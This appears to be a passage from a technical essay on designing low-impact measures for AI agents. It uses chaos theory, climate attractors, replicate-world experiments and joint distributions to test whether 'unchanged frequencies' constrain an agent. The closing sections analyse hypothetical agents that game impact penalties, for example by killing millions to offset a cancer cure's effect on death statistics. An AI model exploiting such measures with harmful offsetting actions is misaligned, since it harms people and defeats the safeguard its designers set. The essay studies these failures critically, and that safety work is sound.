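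Chekroun and colleagues use a general result that the long-run distribution shifts by at most the size of the lasting change multiplied by a factor that grows as mixing slows. This is only an upper limit, so slow mixing allows large shifts but doesn't guarantee them. Slow mixing also makes the averages from a run of fixed length less accurate, which could account for some of the roughness. Still, when the effects of one-off disturbances take a long time to fade, an agent has reason to be more cautious about small lasting changes.

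### How noise and large numbers restore smoothness

Real systems are never as isolated as the logistic map, and random disturbances smooth out the spikes. Hairer and Majda (2009), in *A simple framework to justify linear response theory*, prove that a noisy system's long-run averages have a well-defined slope with respect to a parameter under three conditions. Ensembles must converge exponentially fast to a single distribution, the probabilities of where the system ends up after some fixed time must vary smoothly with the parameter, and extreme states must stay rare enough for all nearby parameter values. The noise need not act on every variable directly. The theory can cover fluids, and Hairer and Majda cite earlier work that established the convergence condition for a randomly stirred two-dimensional fluid.

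The theorem guarantees that the slope exists, but the slope may be very steep. Suppose that without noise an average shifts by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and that noise of strength $\eta$ changes this to

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon + \eta} - \sqrt{\eta}.$$

This formula is only an illustration. For $\eta$ equal to one millionth, the slope at zero is 500. The straight line is accurate for a lasting change of a hundred-millionth, but for a change of one ten-thousandth it overestimates the shift more than fivefold. With weaker noise, the linear range is even narrower. Simulations may miss it altogether because, according to *Response Formulae for n-point Correlations in Statistical Mechanical Systems* (2017), weaker noise makes the smoothness harder to see in runs of finite length.

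Long-run statistics can also change smoothly without outside noise if a system has many parts. *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems* (Wormell and Gottwald, 2018) presents a model in which one large-scale variable follows a logistic map and many small-scale variables weakly influence its growth rate. The small-scale variables also follow logistic maps, so no part of the model responds linearly by itself.

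The large-scale variable nevertheless does so if two conditions hold. First, the combined influence of the small parts has to act like random noise. This happens when the model divides the sum of $M$ independent influences by $\sqrt{M}$, because the fluctuations then keep their size as $M$ grows. Second, the parts must have different growth rates, spread smoothly over some range. Let $\Phi(a)$ be a statistic of one part with growth rate $a$, and let $\nu(a)$ be the density of growth rates among the parts. A lasting change that raises every growth rate by $\varepsilon$ gives the average

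$$\int \Phi(a + \varepsilon)\,\nu(a)\,da = \int \Phi(a)\,\nu(a - \varepsilon)\,da.$$

On the right-hand side, $\varepsilon$ appears only in the smooth function $\nu$, so the average has a slope even though $\Phi$ is jagged. The different parts jump at different values of $\varepsilon$, and averaging smooths out these jumps. If the insect populations of a thousand ponds had exactly the same growth rate, they would all jump at the same value of $\varepsilon$, and their average would jump too.

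A variable's distribution can look smooth even when the system has too few parts for its response to be linear. With 16 small parts, Wormell and Gottwald could barely distinguish the large variable's distribution from that of a system with true random noise, but a statistical test clearly rejected linear response. With 1,024 parts, the results were consistent with linear response.

If the model instead divides the sum by $M$, the fluctuations average out as $M$ grows. The large variable then follows an ordinary logistic map with a fixed growth rate, and linear response fails in the limit of large $M$. *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems* (2019) gives conditions under which averages over many parts have a linear response, including when the parts influence one another only through their average.

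These results make linear response more plausible for a continent's average temperature than for a narrowly defined local event. They do not prove that it holds for the atmosphere, whose parts are neither independent nor weakly connected in such a simple way.

### More than one attractor

Noise and large numbers of parts help when a system has one set of long-run statistics that changes irregularly as its external conditions change. They do not solve the problem when a system has several attractors under the same conditions. Each attractor has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system ends up on it. A one-off disturbance that moves the state from one basin to another changes the long-run statistics, even though the system's rules and external conditions stay the same.

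Depending on $p$ and $q$, the region with wet and dry spells can be transitive, intransitive or almost intransitive, terms Lorenz introduced in *Climatic Determinism* (1968). If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.25, the region is transitive, because whether it started wet or dry soon has little effect on the chance of a wet year. If both are zero, it is intransitive, because it stays in its first state forever. If both are 0.001, it is almost intransitive, and the effect of a one-off disturbance on the chance of a wet year halves only about every 350 years.

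The proofs that a small disturbance doesn't change far-future probabilities assume that any smooth ensemble of starting states spreads over the same attractor. An intransitive system has more than one attractor, and the share of the ensemble that ends up on each depends on where the ensemble started.

### A nudge near a basin boundary

Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes the present state of a region. The region settles into a climate with floods in 10 percent of years if the number is below 0.6, and in 30 percent of years if it is above 0.6. A forecaster knows only that the number is between 0 and 1, so the ensemble is uniform over that range. An agent's action then raises the number by 0.001.

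The chance of the drier climate falls from 60 to 59.9 percent. The chance of a flood in any one distant year was

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 18\%,$$

and it rises to 18.02 percent. These are tiny shifts in the ex-ante odds, but they never decay. In the doubling map, by contrast, a nudge of this size would change the odds only until the ensemble had spread around the circle.

In 999 of 1,000 copies, the nudge does not change which climate the region settles into. In the remaining copy, it permanently moves the region from the drier climate to the wetter one, adding about 200 floods every thousand years.

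The ex-ante odds of a distant flood are therefore 18 percent here, although no trajectory has floods in 18 percent of years. In a mixing system under constant conditions, ex-ante odds and long-run frequencies agree beyond the prediction horizon, so an agent that preserves one preserves the other. Here, an agent that must keep the ex-ante odds within one percentage point may go ahead with the act. If the agent must instead keep the long-run frequencies of the actual world unchanged, the act has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking that instruction, and the agent may never find out whether it did.

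The shift in the odds also depends on what the forecaster knows. The same nudge moves the odds by 10 percentage points if the ensemble is only 0.01 wide and straddles the boundary, but doesn't change them if the whole ensemble lies well to one side. Repeated nudges add up because their effects don't fade. A thousand nudges of 0.001 in the same direction would take the region across the boundary from almost any starting point below it, while a thousand in random directions would typically move it by only about 0.03.

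Chaos can make what happens in the actual world much more sensitive to a nudge without making the odds more sensitive. Suppose the number first goes through eight steps of the doubling map, and the region's climate then depends on which half of the circle it is in. The nudge grows to 0.256 of the circle, so the nudged and unnudged regions end up in different climates in about 51 percent of copies. But switches in one direction almost exactly offset switches in the other, so the odds of each climate stay within 0.1 percentage points of one half. The butterfly argument therefore still applies to the probabilities, even when the act determines which climate the region will have forever.

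### The Atlantic circulation

The best-known candidate for such a switch is the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The circulation carries heat towards north-western Europe. For *Stochastic Bifurcation of the North Atlantic Circulation under a Midrange Future Climate Scenario with the NASA-GISS ModelE* (2023), Romanou, Rind and colleagues ran a climate model ten times with the same moderate greenhouse-gas scenario, changing only the starting state. The circulation stayed strong or recovered in eight runs, but in the other two it nearly stopped at northern latitudes for about 800 years.

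Researchers usually have to add fresh water to a model's North Atlantic to stop the circulation, but Romanou and colleagues added none. They attribute the split to chance variations in how much sea ice drifted into the Irminger Sea, east of Greenland, and melted there. Fresh meltwater is lighter than salty water, so it hinders sinking. As in the example with eight doublings, ordinary variability determined which course each run took. The weak state lasted for centuries but may not be permanent, so the model may be almost intransitive rather than intransitive.

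The large ensembles that support the butterfly comparison showed no sign of such a split in global temperature before 2100, but that does not rule one out in other models or later centuries. In the model that Romanou and colleagues used, an agent's waste heat could plausibly change which runs lose their circulation. Ten runs are too few to show whether it would also change the proportion that do, because two cases out of ten are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Detecting a shift of 0.1 percentage points from 20 percent would take over a million runs with the agent's act and as many without it.

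Models disagree about how close the real circulation is to such a change. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined 34 models under extreme warming or extreme inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*. In every model that was run past 2100 under a high-emission scenario, the deep northern part of the circulation shut down, leaving only a weak, shallow flow. Some runs with lower emissions ended the same way. The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the circulation can lose its deep northern branch without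 stopping altogether. The runs by Romanou and colleagues suggest that a one-off disturbance could decide the outcome, but neither of these two studies shows this.

The speed of a lasting change can matter as well as its final size. Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021), in *Risk of tipping the overturning circulation due to increasing rates of ice melt*, increased the flow of fresh water into a global ocean model at different rates. A fast increase could collapse the circulation at a final flow too low for a slow increase to collapse it. When conditions change slowly, the state can stay within its basin as the boundary moves, but a fast change can leave it outside.

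Lohmann and Ditlevsen also found no well-defined critical rate, because the model's chaotic variability affected whether a given increase caused a collapse. Two plans that end with the same flow of meltwater can have different odds of causing a collapse if one gets there faster, so an agent planning a lasting change cannot judge it by the final conditions alone.

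## Processes that drift or do not repeat

Long-run frequencies are well defined only while external conditions stay constant or repeat, as the seasons do. Suppose warming steadily raises the yearly chance of a flood on some river from 10 to 20 percent over a century, and the chance keeps changing afterwards. The share of flood years then depends on which years are counted, and it may never converge. An average over only the past 30 years is also inaccurate. During the steady rise, it reflects the chance of a flood about 15 years ago, which was 1.5 percentage points lower, and random variation typically shifts it by more than 5 points.

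Drift also affects what "unchanged" means. An agent told to keep floods as frequent as they used to be would have to stop the warming or take control of the river, so it would again have an incentive to prevent change. An instruction to leave flood frequency unchanged makes sense only if the agent compares the frequency at the same date with and without its action. If the chance of a flood in year 50 is 15 percent under the null action, it should also be 15 percent if the agent acts.

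### The distribution at each date

Under drifting conditions, mathematicians replace long-run frequencies with the distribution, at each date, of an ensemble that started long ago. The region with wet and dry spells shows why this works. Let a dry region turn wet with a yearly probability $q$ of 0.25, and let the probability $p_n$ that a wet region turns dry rise from 0.25 to 0.35 over a century. One ensemble starts with every copy wet, the other with every copy dry. If $w_n$ and $v_n$ are the shares of wet copies in year $n$, then

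$$w_{n+1} - v_{n+1} = (1 - p_n - q)(w_n - v_n).$$

The factor in the first bracket falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the difference at least halves every year and is below 0.001 after ten years. After that, both ensembles give practically the same chance of a wet year at any date, even though that chance falls from 50 to about 42 percent over the century.

In a chaotic system, the set of states that such an ensemble occupies at one date is a snapshot attractor. The sequence of these sets over all dates is the pullback attractor, $\mathcal{A}(t)$. Its definition holds the date $t$ fixed and moves the starting time $t_0$ further and further into the past:

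$$\text{distance between } x(t; t_0) \text{ and } \mathcal{A}(t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t_0 \to -\infty.$$

Here $x(t; t_0)$ is the state at time $t$ of a copy that started at $t_0$. The limit moves the start time $t_0$ ever further into the past, because future conditions may never settle.

Tamás Tél and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 as the theory of parallel climate realizations. *The evolution of a non-autonomous chaotic system under non-periodic forcing* (de Melo Viríssimo, Stainforth and Bröcker, 2023) describes these realizations as many evolutions of the same Earth system. They all obey the same physical laws under the same external conditions, but each has its own weather. The observed climate is one of them. According to *Where are the coexisting parallel climates?* (Herein, Haszpra and Tél, 2023), the butterfly effect spreads out a large ensemble within a few weeks, but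 the ensemble takes much longer to match the distribution for its date.

### How long the starting state matters

In *Probabilistic Concepts in a Changing Climate* (2015), Drótos, Bódai and Tél tested the idea on Lorenz's 1984 model of the atmosphere. Its three variables are the strength of the westerly winds and two patterns of large eddies that carry heat towards the pole. The temperature contrast between equator and pole drives the winds. They kept the yearly average of this contrast constant for 100 years, then lowered it steadily for 150, and followed a million copies of the model. After about five years, the distribution of the copies no longer depended on their starting states, even for sets of copies started during the drift.

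A single run gave a poor estimate of these distributions. In one run, the 30-year average of the westerly wind rose from 0.6 to 0.9 between years 50 and 90, although only the season was changing. The ensemble average stayed flat until the drift began, then moved irregularly. After that point, the distribution could change greatly in a single year. With only 100 copies, the ensemble averages were off by about a tenth of the spread among copies, as expected from chance.

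Daron and Stainforth (2013), in *On predicting climate under climate change*, added a slow ocean to the same atmosphere, using two more variables for the differences in ocean temperature and salinity between high and low latitudes. They started 10,000 copies of the model from nearly the same state. Under constant conditions, the ocean variables took about 100 years to approach their long-term distribution.

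With few runs available, climate scientists usually pool the data from a period of about 30 years. This assumes that the distribution over those years matches the distribution over copies at one date. Daron and Stainforth found that adding runs did not always make the method accurate. For salinity around year 30, the pooled data converged on a distribution that misjudged the chance of exceeding some threshold by 18 percentage points. Drift could make pooling even less accurate. In one scenario, the distribution of ocean temperature changed suddenly after about 60 years, and 30 copies examined at that date were likely to give a better estimate than 900 copies pooled over 30 years.

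The preprint by de Melo Viríssimo and colleagues measured the memory of this five-variable model more closely, using ensembles of 1,001 copies.

| Experiment | Variable | External conditions | Years until the start no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drótos and colleagues, atmosphere only | Winds and eddies | Constant or drifting | About 5 |
| Daron and Stainforth, with ocean | Ocean temperature and salinity | Constant | About 100 |
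| de Melo Viríssimo and colleagues, with ocean | Westerly wind | Constant | 19 |
| | Ocean temperature | Constant | 50 |
| | Ocean salinity | Constant | 90 |
| | Ocean temperature | Drifting | 14 to 34 |
| | Ocean salinity | Drifting | 46 to 112 |

The ranges under drift come from eight different starting states. The slow ocean apparently also makes the winds take longer to lose the influence of their starting state. De Melo Viríssimo and colleagues report that even atmospheric variables needed more than 150 years to do so in the larger climate model that Herein, Márfy and colleagues used in *Probabilistic Concepts in Intermediate-Complexity Climate Models*.

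These times depend on how small a difference counts. With 1,001 copies, the statistical test misses differences in probability below about 4 percentage points. Under constant conditions, the difference for ocean temperature shrank by a factor of $e$ roughly every 26 years. If it kept shrinking at that rate, an agent with a tolerance of 0.4 points would have to count the effect for another 60 years.

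The effect can also appear in a variable the agent never changed directly. Two ensembles that began with the same salinity but different ocean temperatures later had very different distributions of salinity, whereas a different starting salinity hardly affected the temperature. An agent that warmed the ocean and then checked only its temperature would miss the change in salinity.

Researchers disagree about how useful the pullback attractor is for the coming decades. Drótos and colleagues argue that only its distributions give sound probabilities for a given date, because they do not depend on the choice of starting states. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change*, a 2019 review, adds that climate projections nearly always start from the end of long simulations of past conditions. De Melo Viríssimo and colleagues reply that such a simulation finds the attractor but not the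 part of it where the real ocean is now. The full distribution includes ocean states that the present ocean could not reach within the next few decades, so it exaggerates the uncertainty about that period.

The second view is more useful for an agent, because both of its ensembles have to start from what it knows about the present. The agent should also apply the same drift to both ensembles. Daron and Stainforth likewise recommend treating future climate as a distribution that depends on present knowledge.

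The speed of the drift also affects the distribution of ocean states. When de Melo Viríssimo and colleagues slowed the drift to a quarter of its original rate, the distribution suddenly widened after about 120 years and narrowed again 40 to 50 years later. The slower drift gave the copies time to spread across a wider attractor that exists only under intermediate conditions. An agent could therefore make some otherwise very rare ocean states likely just by delaying a change in external conditions.

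### Replicate worlds in a music market

Researchers can apply the same method to any process they can simulate. For example, *How can contemporary climate research help to understand epidemic dynamics?*, a 2020 paper, applies snapshot attractors to epidemics. Nobody can rerun a country's history, but experimenters have run small pieces of human and biological history several times in parallel.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They ran two experiments of about equal size. In each, about a fifth of the people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.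 Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. Songs that did best among participants who chose independently rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the second experiment, the website listed songs in order of popularity, which made earlier choices more noticeable. The gap between popular and unpopular songs grew, and so did the differences between worlds.

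Some difference between worlds would arise by chance, because a song in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per world on average. To measure this chance variation, the researchers repeatedly split the independent participants into two random halves and compared each song's share of downloads between them. The shares differed significantly more between the eight worlds than between the halves. The average difference between worlds also stayed fairly stable as more people joined, so there was no sign that the worlds were converging.

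The closest equivalent to a climate in this market is the distribution of a song's success across worlds, given how much people like it when they choose independently. Eight worlds give only a rough estimate of that distribution. If a song came first in three of the eight, its true chance of coming first could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent. Salganik and colleagues also expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics play a part.

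Pólya's urn, a classic model named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how copying can make the effects of early chance events last. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. As the draws continue indefinitely, the share of red balls approaches a limit, and every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each urn therefore has long-run frequencies, but they differ from one urn to the next.

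If an agent adds one red ball at the very start, the chance that red ends up with the majority rises from 50 to 75 percent, and this shift never fades. If the agent waits until the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the chance rises only to 54 percent, and with 5,000 of each it rises to 50.4 percent. Unlike a butterfly's flap, the extra ball shifts the odds in a known direction. If real markets work at all like the urn, an agent that gives a new song a few early downloads cannot claim that its effect will average out.

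### Replicate worlds in bacteria

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes the longer experiment, on evolution, which began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria grow in a liquid that contains a limited amount of glucose, which they feed on, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use citrate under these conditions, although billions of mutations occurred in each one.

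Shortly before generation 31,500, bacteria that could weakly use citrate appeared in one of the experiment's twelve populations. Blount reports in his doctoral dissertation that this population grew several-fold soon after generation 33,000. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years it was still the only one to use citrate.

One success in twelve is compatible with a true probability from 0.2 to 38 percent. The estimate also depends on when someone counts, since no population had succeeded in the first 30,000 generations. It also applies only to this particular set-up. Minnich and Hovde, who criticise the usual interpretation of the experiment, argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that all twelve populations would probably have gained the ability quickly if Lenski had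 started with a different strain.

Early accidents persist in evolution partly because mutations interact. Some mutations help only cells that already carry certain earlier ones, so an early mutation can determine which later ones spread. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that history would not matter in this way if each mutation had the same effect regardless of the others. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called this dependence on the past "the unerasable and determining signature of history".

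Some evolutionary outcomes do not depend on such accidents. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* reports both patterns among replicate populations. One outcome can therefore be nearly certain while another is uncertain in the same set of flasks.

Both experiments support part of the statistical reply. Where replicates exist, ex-ante odds have a clear meaning even for processes that never repeat themselves, and an experimenter could in principle measure whether an act changes those odds. But a single flask does not sample all the outcomes in proportion to the odds over time, and neither does a region that could settle into either of two climates.

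### When only one history exists

There are no replicate worlds for an election, a war or the spread of a new technology, so the odds have to be estimated from a model, and the model's errors carry over to the estimates. Suppose an agent's model of the music market assumes that every listener chooses independently. In that model, one early download adds one download to the final total and practically nothing to the song's chance of becoming a hit. If listeners in fact copy one another, as in the urn, the model misses nearly all of the effect, and the agent would honestly but wrongly report that the odds had not changed.

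A single observed history can still partly test a model. Herein and colleagues call a climate ensemble credible if it has first converged on the distribution for each date, and the observed record then stays within the spread of its copies and behaves like any one of them. But a model can pass this test by spreading its copies too widely. Passing is also weak evidence about how the odds respond to a particular act, because the record doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

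### Irreversible events

Some events permanently limit what can happen next. *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters*, a 2019 study, follows an ensemble of model copies through changes in external conditions that can freeze the whole planet. The snapshot attractor splits into a frozen part and a warm part, and the share of copies in each part gives the probability of ending up there. Almost no copy has a climate like the one described by the ensemble's average temperature.

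An agent that preserved only averages could go badly wrong here. Suppose a species has an even chance of dying out or stabilising at 10,000 animals. The average is 5,000, which the agent could preserve by holding the population at exactly 5,000 in every copy. That would remove all risk of extinction and any chance of a larger population.

Extinction also defeats comparisons over infinite time. If a species has a constant yearly risk $h$ of dying out, the probability that it is gone after $t$ years is

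$$1 - (1 - h)^t.$$

For any $h$ above zero, this approaches 1. If an agent's act raises the yearly risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the expected survival time falls from 1,000 years to 100.

| Years after the act | Extinct without the act | Extinct with the act | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 34.6 |
| 250 | 22.1% | 91.9% | 69.8 |
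| 1,000 | 63.2% | Nearly 100% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 0.005 |

An agent that looked only one year ahead would find a small effect, and one that looked 10,000 years ahead would find almost none. Neither would notice that the act had made extinction within a few centuries very likely.

A disturbance can leave the risk of extinction unchanged and still change which copies lose the species. Suppose an agent's waste heat rearranges the weather over the next 50 years, and the species' survival depends on the weather. If the risk is 4.9 percent with or without the heat, then in about 46 of 1,000 copies the species dies out when it would otherwise have survived, and in about 46 others it survives when it would otherwise have died out. The odds of storms are also unchanged, but a copy that loses one storm will have others later, so its long-run frequency of storms stays the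 same, whereas extinction is permanent.

### The choice of time window

Drótos and colleagues suggest a way to restrict an ensemble to a chosen period when a system's variables change at very different speeds. They point out that an ensemble for questions about the twenty-first century should not include ice ages. The copies of the system therefore start with the same values of the slow variables and widely different values of the fast ones. After a while, the fast variables settle into a distribution that holds while the slow variables barely change.

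Under this scheme, a one-off change to a fast variable counts as weather, and a one-off change to a slow variable counts as climate. A longer window can reverse the classification. In the five-variable model, an agent that warmed the ocean once would change the climate for someone planning the next ten years. For someone interested only in conditions two centuries ahead, the same act would count as weather, because its effect on the odds would have faded by then.

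The scheme needs a gap between fast and slow variables, and Drótos and colleagues hope that most models have a reasonable cutoff. Human history has no obvious cutoff. A hit song may last for months, a building for decades, a border for centuries and an extinction forever. The effect of an act may be indistinguishable from background variation on one of these time scales but permanent on another.

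An agent could avoid choosing a single window by comparing the odds at many dates, from the next day to the distant future, and counting the largest difference. This would catch both the extinction risk that peaks after about 250 years and a drought that begins and ends within 30 years. It would also make the agent rely on its model's predictions for the distant future, which nobody can have checked yet.

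## What unchanged frequencies leave out

Comparing the odds of each event at many dates still leaves an agent free to change which events occur together or follow one another. The agent could keep the chance of drought at 10 percent in every region and every year, and still determine whether droughts strike all regions at once or keep returning to one region for a decade.

A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one variable by itself. A joint distribution gives the probabilities of combinations of values that several variables take at the same time, and a path distribution gives the probabilities of whole histories. The path distribution determines the other two, but many path distributions can have the same joint distributions, and many joint distributions can have the same marginals.

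### Two coins that always agree

Suppose a company has bid for two contracts and wins each one if a separate fair coin lands heads. An agent rigs the second toss so it always matches the first. Each coin still lands heads half the time, and the company still wins one contract on average. But its chance of winning neither has risen from 25 to 50 percent, which may decide whether it survives.

Before the change, each of the four combinations had a probability of 1/4. Afterwards, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 1/2, and the mixed results never occur. The total variation distance between the two joint distributions is

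$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The event "the coins agree" shows the whole difference, since its probability rises from 50 to 100 percent.

Harvests can change in the same way. Suppose two regions grow most of a continent's grain, and each loses its harvest in one year out of ten. If the failures are independent, both harvests fail in the same year about once a century. If an agent builds an irrigation scheme that makes both regions depend on the same river, the harvests may always fail together, once every ten years. Each region would still lose its harvest as often as before, so farmers who looked only at their own region's records would not notice the change.

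The largest gap in any one variable clearly separated harmless waste heat from control of half the world, but it is zero in both examples. Armstrong and Levinstein, however, compare joint distributions, because each of their cells is a complete list of values. Their penalty for the two coins is 1/4.

Checking every pair of variables is not enough either. Suppose three coin tosses decide three contracts, with heads winning a contract, and an agent arranges the tosses so that the number of heads is always even. Each coin is still fair, and any two are still independent. But the company can no longer win all three contracts, and its chance of losing all three doubles from 12.5 to 25 percent. The same arrangement with 100 coins leaves the odds for every group of 99 unchanged. Christiano's XOR model also has this structure, but in the contracts example the structure hides a large change from anyone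 who watches all but one of the coins.

A complete check therefore has to cover every combination of the variables, and 40 yes-or-no variables have more than a trillion combinations. No record is long enough to estimate that many probabilities directly, so an agent would need a model of which variables affect which others. An agent that modeled the two harvests as independent would miss the effect of its own irrigation scheme.

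### The same frequencies in a different order

A river that is in flood 1 percent of the time may overflow for three or four days every year, or for five straight weeks once every ten years. The frequency is the same, but the second pattern could destroy a town that copes well with the first.

A model with two variables shows how an agent could change the order of events without changing any frequency. Let $X$ consist of a region's rainfall and the temperature of a nearby sea, each measured as a deviation from its average, and let

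$$dX = (-I + \omega J)X\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW.$$

The term $-X\,dt$ pulls both variables back towards their averages, and $dW$ adds random noise. $J$ rotates a vector by 90 degrees, so the term with $\omega$ makes the state circle around the average. Rainfall and sea temperature then affect each other's later values.

For every value of $\omega$, both variables settle into the same bell curve with variance 1 and are independent of each other at any one date. The rotation only carries states around circles centred on the average, and the density is the same all the way round each circle. But the autocorrelation of rainfall changes from

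$$e^{-t} \quad \text{to} \quad e^{-t}\cos \omega t.$$

Suppose time is in years, $\omega$ is $\pi$, and a year counts as dry if its rainfall reading is below average. The correlation between readings one year apart is $-0.37$ with the rotation and $+0.37$ without it. A dry year therefore tends to precede a wet one with the rotation, but another dry one without it.

| Event | Without rotation | With rotation ($\omega = \pi$) |
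|---|---|---|
| A given year is dry | 50% | 50% |
| Two given years in a row are dry | 31% | 19% |
| Three given years in a row are dry | 20% | 8% |

An agent that added the rotation would make long droughts rarer, and one that removed it would more than double the chance of three dry years in a row. If either agent checked each distant year separately, it would find a 50 percent chance of a dry year. The joint distribution of rainfall and sea temperature at any one of those dates would not reveal the change either.

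The rotation is one of a large family of such changes. In a noisy system with a settled density $\rho$, adding a flow $Y$ to the equations of motion changes the density at the rate $-\operatorname{div}(\rho Y)$. The density therefore stays the same if

$$\operatorname{div}(\rho Y) = 0,$$

which means that the added flow carries as much probability into every small region as it carries out. With two variables, one can choose almost any smooth function $\psi$ that fades quickly enough far from the average and set $Y = J\nabla\psi/\rho$. An agent could therefore choose from infinitely many changes to the dynamics that preserve every frequency at a single date. Linear response covers only small lasting changes, but this condition holds for flows of any strength.

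Lorenz's butterfly replaces one sequence of weather events with another from the same path distribution. The rotation changes the path distribution itself, so it changes how likely each kind of sequence is. An instruction that permits any change in sequence would permit both.

Comparing path distributions would detect the rotation, but total variation distance is too sensitive. A much weaker rotation, with $\omega = 0.1$, changes the chance of two dry years in a row by only 0.03 percentage points. Yet for someone who records both variables continuously, the distance between the two path distributions is about 0.04 after one year, 0.38 after 100 years and almost 1 after 10,000. Almost any lasting change, however harmless, would eventually receive the maximum penalty. It is more practical to list the features of a history that matter, such as the length of droughts, and set a tolerance for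 each, but this requires knowing in advance which features matter.

### Curing cancer and restoring the death rate

Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that cures cancer and then takes "offsetting actions" to keep the Earth's annual death statistics constant. The agent does this because the cure changes the odds of later events by design.

Suppose 60 million people would die each year without the agent, 10 million of them from cancer. If the agent cures cancer, annual deaths fall to 50 million. If it also kills 10 million people each year in other ways, the total returns to 60 million. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, $U = u - \mu R$, both plans have the same score $u$ because both cure cancer. If $R$ measures the change in annual deaths, the plan with the killings has no penalty. The agent therefore prefers that plan for every positive $\mu$, and raising $\mu$ strengthens the preference.

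Chaos removed this incentive for the weather but does not remove it here, because a cancer cure has a predictable effect on the death rate.

Monitoring joint distributions separates poisoning deaths from cancer deaths, but killing people still adds almost nothing to the penalty for curing cancer. The cure alone takes the probability that a million people die of cancer next year from nearly 1 to nearly 0, which already brings the total variation distance between the joint distributions close to its maximum. Arbital warns that an intended consequence could "max out and blur" an impact measure in this way.

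Adding up the changes in separate variables avoids that limit but can still reward killing. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the sizes of the changes, in millions, in cancer deaths, other deaths and total deaths. The cure alone scores 10 + 0 + 10 = 20, and the cure with the killings scores 10 + 10 + 0 = 20. Killing gets the lower penalty once the designers add variables such as food sales, rents or pension payments, because these depend on how many people are alive and hardly at all on causes of death. A list of billions of variables would probably contain many such variables.

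Monitoring whole histories would stop an agent from satisfying a ten-year average by letting people live for nine years and killing 100 million in the tenth. But an agent that has to match the baseline year by year still has a reason to kill 10 million people each year. It also has a reason to cancel the later effects of the cure, including the births of children to people it saved.

Exempting cancer deaths and holding the number of deaths from every other cause constant would not work, because people who survive cancer eventually die of something else. In a population with 60 million births a year and no long-term growth, annual deaths must return to 60 million. With cancer gone, other causes will then account for all 60 million instead of 50 million. An agent that had to keep deaths from other causes at 50 million would have to interfere ever more deeply in people's lives.

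A better variable is a living person's yearly risk, at a given age, of dying from each cause other than cancer. The cure leaves most of these risks roughly unchanged, and mass killing raises them. But this variable still penalizes some benefits. If hospitals no longer have to treat cancer, they may treat heart disease better and lower the risk of dying from it. The agent would then have a reason to prevent that improvement unless the designers had exempted it too.

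Arbital points out that exempting every consequence of the completed task would permit too much, because the cure might replicate and consume the biosphere. People would consider better heart treatment acceptable and the destruction of the biosphere bad, but an agent would need to know a lot about human values to draw this distinction, and low impact was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

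Arbital considers a more neutral rule, which permits consequences shared by most ways of doing the task. Most ways of painting cars pink let people see that their cars are pink, and few involve paint that replicates. The rule works poorly for an agent told to shut down a nuclear power plant, because people would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown released more. As a fallback, an impact measure could rank a plan's side effects by size so that human operators can approve or reject the largest ones. The measure would then only have to find the large effects, because the operators would decide which are harmful.

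Armstrong and Levinstein's method of conditioning on a result is another way to avoid this problem. People would then announce a cure both in the world with the agent and in the baseline. If the announcement is true, people also live longer in the baseline, so the agent has no extra survivors to offset and would be penalized for killing anyone.

The method works only if the announcement is reliable in the baseline, and for an ambitious task it may not be. Suppose that without the agent, the chance of a real cure within ten years is one in a million, and the chance of a mistaken announcement is one in 10,000. The cure is then real in only about 1 percent of the baseline worlds that have an announcement. In the other 99 percent, people go on dying of cancer, so the agent's real cure again counts as a huge change, which the agent could reduce by killing people. Armstrong and Levinstein ask for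 a task that has a reasonable chance of success without the AI, as in their stock-picking example.

### The same totals with different victims

A total can also stay the same while the people harmed change. Suppose a factory's fumes kill ten people a year on the east side of a town, and an agent moves the chimney so that the fumes kill ten a year on the west side instead. The town's death rate stays the same. Separate variables for the two sides would reveal the change, because the agent can predict it.

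If the agent's waste heat displaced a hurricane months later, the storm would harm different people. Every town's odds of being hit would be the same as before, so no list of variables would reveal the change. Moral philosophers have debated whether unchanged odds excuse such effects, mostly when discussing ordinary human acts.

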